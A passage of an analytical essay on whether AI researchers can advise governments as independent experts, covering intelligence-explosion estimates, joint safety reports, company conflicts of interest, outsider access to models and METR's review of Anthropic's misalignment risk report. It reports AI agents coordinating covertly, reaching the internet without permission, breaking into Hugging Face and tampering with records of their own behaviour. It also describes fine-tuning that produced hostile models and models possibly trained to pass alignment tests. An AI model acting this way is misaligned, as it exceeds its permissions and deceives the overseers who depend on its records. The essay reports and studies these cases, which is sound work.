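The most prominent joint statement of concern in 2026 is the paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. They argue that AI systems could soon do most, perhaps all, AI research, which might compress years of progress into months and leave people unable to supervise the results.

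Part of their case rests on a quantity that researchers can estimate. Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. Each software improvement lets those chips run more or better AI researchers, but further improvements gradually get harder to find. Chan and colleagues express the balance between these two effects as a number, r. Roughly, each time the total research done so far doubles, the AI workforce doubles r times.

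- If r is 1.5, the workforce grows by a factor of 2¹·⁵, or about 2.8. The next doubling takes twice as much research, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 70% of the time, so progress speeds up.
- If r is 0.7, the workforce grows by a factor of only about 1.6. The next doubling takes about 23% longer, so progress slows down.

Chan and colleagues cite a study of historical data that estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

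But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They want companies to disclose how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, which would help settle the question.

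Some researchers go well beyond the paper's cautious wording. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging the two figures would make little sense, because Irving's has no stated time limit and Williams's depends on what governments do.

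### The sceptical position

According to Field, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe to be effectively zero. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarises the argument of critics such as the computer scientist François Chollet that diminishing returns and other basic constraints would stop AI from rapidly improving itself beyond human control. In terms of the model above, these critics expect r to be below 1 or something else to become the bottleneck.

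Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different objection, which could hold even if AI research sped up enormously. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly. They also think people can control AI systems with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. Chan and colleagues partly agree, saying that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology as a whole, since physical experiments and new supply chains take time.

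The two sides can also agree on the facts of an incident and still draw different lessons from it. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their own behaviour. To someone who thinks of AI systems as agents, this looks like an early loss of control. A sceptic could call it a failure of ordinary computer security that better engineering would fix.

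### Disagreement about policy

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. The sample leans towards people who take the subject seriously, because the interviewers looked for people who had written about self-improving AI and asked participants to suggest others. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to talk.

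The interviewees were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if a company crossed them. Participants in the IDAIS meetings have endorsed such a limit on self-improving AI, but some interviewees thought that particular remedies could do more harm than the problem. Almost all the interviewees favoured making companies more transparent. This agreement is modest, but it matters because people can support a transparency rule without accepting a particular probability of disaster.

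### A smaller community within the profession

AI researchers as a whole are a discipline in Haas's sense. AI safety researchers are a better candidate for an epistemic community, since they share more causal beliefs and a clearer policy aim. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety research to philosophical writing about existential risk and finds a strong influence from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many members of that movement prioritize the long-term future. Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination, often use the same terms as safety researchers but have different motives and methods.

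Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the safety network's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions in 2024, and described the network as an epistemic community. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that close ties and a common vocabulary gave a fairly small group considerable influence over policy. They also found that its members relied heavily on trust and reputation, and they warned of a monoculture. Prize money could contribute to one, because a donor who pays for answers to a question also helps decide which questions people study, and researchers who doubt the premise have less reason to enter.

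Haas's definition of an epistemic community includes shared values, so the reliance on reputation is a more serious problem. An epistemic community's agreement is useful to officials only if members reached it by testing claims, and a group that recruits people who already agree may look united without having tested much. In response, *Epistemic Norms* proposes a code of conduct under which safety researchers would publish their materials, document their methods and disclose the results of attempts to break their own systems, so that outsiders could challenge their work. The code would address this weakness if researchers adopted it, but it could not change who funds the field.

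Concern about extreme risk extends well beyond this network. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, also signed the paper by Chan and colleagues. He, Hinton and Horvitz had established careers in AI decades before effective altruism existed. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the concern as the product of one movement's money and culture, but it does not show that most of the profession agrees with them.

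### How joint reports handle dissent

AI researchers who disagree sharply in public have worked together on the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned to give themselves a common evidence base. Bengio chairs it, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The senior advisers include Hinton, Dietterich, Narayanan, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Kapoor is one of the writers.

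They manage this partly by leaving out policy recommendations, and the report does not necessarily represent any one contributor's views. Outside specialists review the early drafts. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then comment on a combined version. The writers decide what to change, and no government or reviewer has a veto.

Where experts disagree, the writers usually describe the range of views. For instance, they report that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI replaces, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. They also present four scenarios for progress up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, without choosing between them. They do take a position on loss of control, writing that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas. Their evidence for this stops in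 December 2025, before the Hugging Face incident.

The United Nations has a newer body with a similar task, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Members serve three-year terms and the panel is due to report every year, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Its members all serve in a personal capacity and include Haitao Song and Jian Wang from China, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer from the United States, and Andrei Neznamov from Russia.

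The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and a full report is due in 2027. The panel must record both consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. Members affirm a "broad consensus" but don't have to endorse every point. They agreed that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that weak risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. This wording gives no probability, so a member who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both sign it.

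The co-chairs used stronger language when the United Nations (2026) released the report. Ressa said the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. UN News (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait". The panel itself has no mandate to give political advice of this kind.

Both bodies have had trouble with the United States, the country that matters most. It supported the first *International AI Safety Report* but declined to back the second, although it commented on drafts. China has a nominee on that report's advisory panel, but the United States does not. The General Assembly approved the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China and Russia voted in favour. The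 panel's findings went to all 193 member states at a meeting in Geneva that July, but a scientific consensus has limited use in arms control if one of the two main parties rejects the body that produced it.

The two reports are also less independent than they appear. Bengio leads one and jointly leads the other, and he co-wrote the policy proposals by Chan and colleagues. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the other report. None of this is improper, and a small field has few suitable people. But a government that distrusts Bengio's views on extinction has an easy excuse to discount both reports.

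### How much agreement is enough?

The Western experts at Geneva in 1958 disagreed about a test ban, but they could design a monitoring network together because they shared theories and instruments and had a narrow question to answer. AI researchers have some of the same common ground. They build systems with the same mathematical methods, run the same benchmarks and can often repeat one another's experiments. An American and a Chinese laboratory that tested the same model in the same way should get similar results. But researchers have no accepted formula for turning those results into a probability of disaster, whereas seismologists could estimate an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude. AI experts' disagreement is also much wider than the dispute over Soviet yields was. Named experts' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero to the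 99% that Field attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

AI researchers could therefore probably give joint advice on what a particular system did in a test, how reliable the test was and what companies should report. They could not honestly give governments a single estimate of the risk of extinction, and a treaty that depended on one would be easy to attack. In Haas's theory, members of an epistemic community also share a policy aim. The two international reports deliberately have no policy aim, which makes it easier to include sceptics but leaves governments to decide what follows from the science.

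Better data might eventually bring the sides closer, particularly on whether AI research can speed itself up. It could also widen their disagreement at first, as the Hardtack II data did after the Geneva conference.

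## Can employees of competing companies advise as independent experts?

Many of the people who know frontier models best own shares in the companies that build them. An AI agreement could reduce the value of those shares, and confidentiality terms limit what they may tell officials. Nuclear weapons physicists also had interests to protect and secrets to keep, but their secrets belonged to the government they advised.

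### Two kinds of employer

The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore for the US government, the only customer for their bombs. Physicists' salaries there did not depend on sales. They could still have a stake in the arms race, as Livermore's founders did when they opposed a test ban. Some advisers also had hidden contracts with weapons makers.

Most AI experts work for private companies. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The pay is high. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) cites a 2018 newspaper report that specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

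Shares may affect judgement more than salaries do. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a value that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A researcher who owned 0.001% of a $2 trillion company would have $20 million in shares, and would lose $2 million if a treaty cut the company's value by a tenth. If the researcher opposed the treaty, an official could not tell whether the reason was the evidence or the money, and the researcher may not know either.

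| | Weapons physicist | Frontier AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | One government | Businesses, consumers and governments |
| Pay | Salary, sometimes consulting contracts | Salary and shares |
| Who controls the secrets | The government that wants advice | The employer |
| Sharing data with a rival laboratory | The government could order it | The companies' lawyers have to agree terms |
| What dissent can cost | The clearance | The job, unvested shares and access to the models |

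A weapons physicist could share almost everything with a cleared official but very little with the public. AI researchers are closer to the opposite position. Employees have said on social media that AI could kill everyone, but they may not give a government the internal test results behind that opinion unless the company agrees or a law protects them.

Companies can also influence what their researchers publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that people there who tried to publish research on AI's risks felt a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say over what was appropriate. He gave up shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth because he would not sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped such agreements weeks later, after they became public.

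Oppenheimer lost his clearance partly for dissenting, but kept his job directing a research institute in Princeton. An AI researcher who quits in protest can usually find another well-paid job too. The consequences of dissent are harder to see when confidential information is involved. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of such information. Those reports alone do not show that the company was punishing dissent, but a colleague thinking of talking to an official would probably take them into account.

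### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on methods for training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. He thought that staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because no rival would be as careful.

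Coxon left Anthropic with no shares because he had worked there for four months and they vest after six. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company as well. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but was concerned about what the pressure would do in future. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what he believes and fears, but it revealed no hidden fact that a government could act on.

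Two senior colleagues backed Coxon without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both kept their jobs at the time, which suggests Anthropic tolerates blunt opinions. Coxon thinks executives are less open. In a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

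David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear power plant. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable.

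Robinson's criticism is more useful to an official than an estimate of the probability of extinction, because it concerns a procedure an inspector could examine. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Executives at both companies have also argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan points out that the consequences can be more severe when those models do go wrong.

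### Leaving or staying

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that an American company must reach self-improving AI before China does, and each company's belief that it alone would use such a system morally.

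Bengio admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he did not want to believe that his life's work could do harm. He was a university professor without a large shareholding, so company employees are probably at least as vulnerable to such self-serving reasoning. Coxon instead described a kind of fatalism among his colleagues, in which people accept that the race will happen and try to do their own part of it safely.

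The letter is also a recruitment pitch. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, and he writes that it needs more people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero has no shareholders, but its funding depends on governments continuing to think its approach is promising.

Bengio concedes that staff who stay have access to far more information and resources than the public. They can see unreleased models, help decide which tests to run and object before a launch. If the most worried researchers all left, the companies would presumably continue with people who worry less. A former employee's knowledge of the best models may also go out of date within months, much faster than knowledge of bomb design did in the 1950s.

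Physicists could examine secret work without depending on a laboratory for their living. Bethe, for example, was a professor at Cornell for most of his career, but he kept his security clearance and consulted at Los Alamos. AI researchers have no comparable status. When they leave a company, they normally lose access to its models, and outside reviewers see only what the company chooses to show them.

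### What whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or who report a breach of the act itself. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally.

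The protection is narrow. It covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher like Coxon, who worked on training, might not qualify. Covered staff can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who can investigate. The act doesn't protect a post on social media or an essay in a magazine, and it doesn't mention foreign scientists or international bodies. A general belief that superintelligence will be dangerous would probably not count as a specific danger. Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities.

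The European Union's whistleblower rules, which have applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, are broader. They cover contractors as well as employees and sometimes protect people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act. But they too deal with breaking the law, and a company could obey every rule and still have test results that treaty negotiators would want to see.

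A technical adviser needs permission to answer officials' ordinary questions, such as how often an evaluation misses a dangerous ability or how much compute a new training method saves. Whistleblower law is designed for emergencies, and these answers would not reveal any wrongdoing, so in most cases no law would protect an employee who gave them without the company's consent.

### Testing a rival's models

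Competing companies could partly make up for their employees' conflicts of interest by checking each other. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. According to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, they later came close to a more formal arrangement.

According to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, the agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have received access to the other's commercial models through the interface that software developers use, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The deal excluded unreleased models, which was a serious gap because several of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026 involved models that companies were still testing internally.

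The companies then abandoned the plan for reasons they have not made public. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) suggests two obstacles. A rival could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a technique called distillation. And if a company released a model after a competitor had warned about it in writing, anyone harmed by the model could use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar, said the liability "would be enormous".

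The distillation argument is not very convincing for this deal, because paying customers can already send requests to commercial models and the testers would have promised to keep no data. Liability seems a better explanation, though it is a guess. If it is right, the companies avoided the tests because the results might have been useful. Ehsan thinks a rule that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage of going first. But Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies certifying each other could shut out smaller ones without making anyone much safer.

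Los Alamos and Livermore were also rivals, and each had reasons to find fault with the other's designs. The government owned both laboratories' work and could ask one to review the other's, even if their lawyers or directors objected.

### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI did issue a joint statement a few months later, on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). They announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

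The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, as saying, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Even so, Prince said he could not give all the details yet.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects American government systems, had reportedly asked both companies to halt their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report of the request, which would have limited any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request by 4 December.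 The joint statement did not mention it and announced no pause. The two companies instead endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compares the situation to "a secret regulatory regime". According to a copy of the article posted by the forum user interstice (2026), the administration and the companies had been talking privately since the summer, and it is unclear whether every company agreed to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

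If the report is right, the NSA wanted something like a wartime laboratory inside each company. The laboratory's members would have knowledge that officials badly needed and regular contact with a powerful agency, which would meet two of the six conditions for influence. But they could not discuss their methods with outside cryptographers, let alone Chinese ones. The Geneva talks worked as well as they did because the seismic waves were not secret, even though the bombs were. A foreign expert can check a claim about a cipher only by seeing the attack or reproducing it.

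Other researchers may eventually reproduce the result, because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and a capable team in any country could look for them. Secrecy would at best give people time to replace the old systems. That may justify secrecy in this case, but it would be a bad precedent for evidence about AI risk in general, since governments could come to regard any surprising ability of a frontier model as a security secret.

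The episode also counts in the companies' favour, because they reported a danger that their own products had exposed and gave the same account despite competing fiercely. But the announcement advertised how capable their unreleased models are, and outsiders cannot yet check it. The companies issued the announcement in their own names, without naming the researchers who made the discoveries.

### When chief executives call for a slowdown

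In September 2026, Bengio, Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to the UN Security Council. Bengio said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. By his account, the two executives gave speeches very similar to his, so the diplomats heard much the same warning from the companies' leaders as from a critic of the companies.

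This agreement may be credible, because executives who say their own product is dangerous seem to be speaking against their interests, which normally makes a witness more believable. But it may also serve those interests. A company near the front of a race may gain if a government slows everyone at once, because its rivals lose the chance to catch up. The same executives kept developing and selling more powerful models while giving these warnings.

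On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its latest training plans by at least six weeks. The Chinese edition of the technology site InfoQ describes his proposals in *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), whose title quotes a reader who hoped Google would crush Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei wants a compulsory waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Regulators could extend the period. Anthropic will first try a 14-day wait itself. Within hours of the announcement, OpenAI published two safety principles for the whole industry.

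Online critics accused Anthropic of seeking a federal charter like a bank's, and OpenAI of wanting a freeze before it ran out of money. They offered no proof of either motive, but officials can examine how much each proposal would burden the company making it. A six-week delay would set Anthropic back whether or not other companies followed. A waiting period would most burden companies that already use AI heavily in their research, which probably include Anthropic. An expensive licensing system would be more suspect, because large companies could afford it more easily than small ones. Anthropic has accepted 14 days for itself but wants 60 to 90 days for everyone, which shows roughly how far it will go alone.

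Scientists outside the companies have made some of the same demands. In October, 400 of them, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international AI regulator and for companies to disclose AI security breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Their motives are easier to trust, but their request for disclosure shows how much they depend on the companies for facts.

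None of these speakers has persuaded the American president. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Musk also supported a slower pace, but Donald Trump rejected calls for one and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration has introduced a nominally voluntary review of new models before release.

### Do employees have power of their own?

Haydn Belfield argued in 2020 that AI workers have two sources of power. Officials listen to them as an epistemic community, and Belfield thought the conditions for influence that Cross had collected favoured them. Their employers also have to listen, because skilled AI workers are too scarce to replace easily. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that researchers can "vote with their feet".

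Belfield's best example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI. About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against it in April 2018, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. The same year, 50 researchers announced a boycott of a South Korean university over its work with an arms company, and the university soon promised not to develop autonomous weapons. Protests at several companies against contracts with American immigration agencies were less clearly successful.

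Belfield also saw weaknesses. Few technology workers belonged to unions, non-disclosure agreements kept people quiet even after they left, and universities were training more AI specialists. Estimates of how many specialists already existed ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, so it was unclear how scarce they were.

Later events have confirmed that workers have bargaining power, but not that they will use it for caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The board gave way within days. The employees' loyalty may have been sincere, but the threat also protected their money, because they were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The victory over Project Maven lasted only until February 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to build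 AI for weapons.

The July 2026 statement, in which employees asked for tools to slow AI development, differs in kind from the Maven letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). It does not ask any company to slow down now, so signing it carried little risk for most employees. The statement shows that staff at rival companies can agree on a policy aim, as Haas's definition requires, but it does not show that they would keep to that aim if their employers opposed it.

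Staff concern may still have had some effect inside the companies. Nolan writes that it was part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated how their models had broken into outside systems. The break-ins gave the companies plenty of other reasons to pause.

AI systems now threaten the scarcity that Belfield's second source of power depends on. They already write most of the approved code at Anthropic. Suppose people do 20% of a company's research work and AI systems do the rest. If a tenth of the staff walked out and the remaining work could carry on without them, the company might lose only 2% of its output, compared with 10% when people did everything. But if the people who left were the only ones who could choose experiments or judge whether a new model was safe to use, the company might have to stop much of the remaining work too, and a small group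 would have more bargaining power than before.

Belfield's first source of power may last longer. An official who doubts a company's account of its models will still want to ask someone who has worked on them, even after that person's labour becomes easy to replace. But as AI systems do more of the work, fewer people will understand it in detail, and the companies will have more control over who those people are.

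## What do academics lose when they cannot study frontier systems?

A government that distrusts company scientists could ask a university instead. Most professors own no shares in AI companies and can publish without asking a company's lawyers. But most can use a frontier model only as a customer does, by sending it requests and reading the answers. They can learn a lot this way, but not how the developer trained the model or what the next model can already do.

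### What each kind of access allows

Outsiders can have several kinds of access to a model. They may be able to fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on extra examples, or to see its activations, which are the numbers it computes while it works on a request.

| Access | What an outsider can check | What an outsider still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or programming interface | How a released model answers chosen requests | Why it gives those answers |
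| Fine-tuning | How easily extra training removes safeguards or changes behaviour | What the original training did |
| Activations | Whether the model registers something its answer omits, such as signs of a test | Where that behaviour came from |
| Full weights | All of the above, with exact repeats and any alteration | The training data, and the company's monitoring of its own systems |
| Training data and logs | Whether the model saw the test answers or learned to pass safety tests | Models the company has not disclosed |
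| Unreleased models | Dangerous abilities, before the public can use them | What later models will do |

Researchers can readily find a model's faults through its interface, but they cannot easily rule faults out. If a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests that a researcher sends, the researcher can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 0.1% of such requests. At that rate, a million requests could still produce 1,000 failures. The estimate also holds only for requests like those tested, and only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

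Research on one failure illustrates what deeper access to a model adds. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The altered model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The researchers needed only OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to discover this, but the service did not let them see what had changed inside the model. OpenAI's staff could read the activations, and they traced the behaviour to internal features associated with villainous characters. Outside researchers found a comparable mechanism in small models whose weights anyone can download.

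Training records matter most for claims about safety. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. A professor could repeat a published test many times and get the same good score without learning whether training had this effect.

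### Computing power and people

Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. The report estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, cost about $170 million to train. The hypothetical training run described earlier, which used 100,000 chips for 90 days, would cost about $430 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

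Academic budgets are far smaller than this. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in 2024 and found that most could use between one and eight chips for days at a time. About 85% had no money for cloud computing. Eight chips would take about 3,000 years to finish the 90-day run. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced chips and would take about four and a half years if nobody else used it.

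In 2023 an American government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, roughly the cost of renting chips for that one run. A smaller pilot began in January 2024, partly using computing time and credits that companies donated, so some of the researchers who might check the companies also depend on them for computing power.

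Researchers can study a model for much less than it cost to train, but even running one can be difficult. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H100 chips has only 640 gigabytes of chip memory. A laboratory with such a server would have to find a second one or compress the model, which might change the behaviour its researchers wanted to study.

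Researchers have also moved to industry. As companies came to hire most new AI PhDs in North America, the share who went into academia fell from 42% in 2011 to 20% in 2022, according to the *AI Index Report 2024*. Nur Ahmed and colleagues found that industry's hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006. Few researchers return. The *AI Index* found that the share of new AI faculty who came from industry fell from 13% in 2019 to 7% in 2022. These figures are a few years old, but the high pay companies offered in 2025 is unlikely to have reversed the trend.

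Some professors keep a part-time post at a company, which gives them access to frontier systems but also creates the conflicts of interest they could have avoided by working only at a university.

### Permission to test

Companies help outside researchers, but on their own terms. OpenAI's programme for researchers has offered up to $1,000 in API credits to applicants the company selects. The credits cover a useful number of test questions but give no access to activations, weights or training logs.

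A researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour may also break the company's terms of service, which commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that fear of a lawsuit or a suspended account discourages this research. They asked companies for a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, which would stop companies from closing these researchers' accounts, perhaps by letting universities vouch for them in advance. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

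Such promises are voluntary, and American law has not provided a substitute. In October 2024 the US government rejected a request to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the copyright law against breaking digital locks.

European law gives regulators more access than it gives researchers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code, but universities have no such right. The EU's Digital Services Act entitles approved researchers to data from very large online platforms and search engines to study the risks of those services, but it was not designed to give access to the internals of AI models. The AI Act's code of practice comes closest to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. Companies that sign it promise to give suitable independent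 evaluators free access and not to retaliate for good-faith testing, but signing is optional.

American companies have recently promised more too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It also says Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. This is far more access than an ordinary professor can get.

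### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, with less access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable, which the company calls Model 2, was unreleased, so nobody could check the report's claims about it by buying access.

In one section of the report, Anthropic makes eight claims about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The claims include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about.

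In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact their text or stop its publication but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

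Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have examined every argument carefully and still been too confident in the monitoring.

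A person can accept a conclusion and distrust the method behind it without contradiction. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is not an immediate catastrophic risk, whatever its aims. But that reason no longer applies once models improve enough, and the company would then need a method that works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method gives a result of "low risk" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. An official who was already 80% sure that the risk was low should be only about 84% sure after seeing that result.

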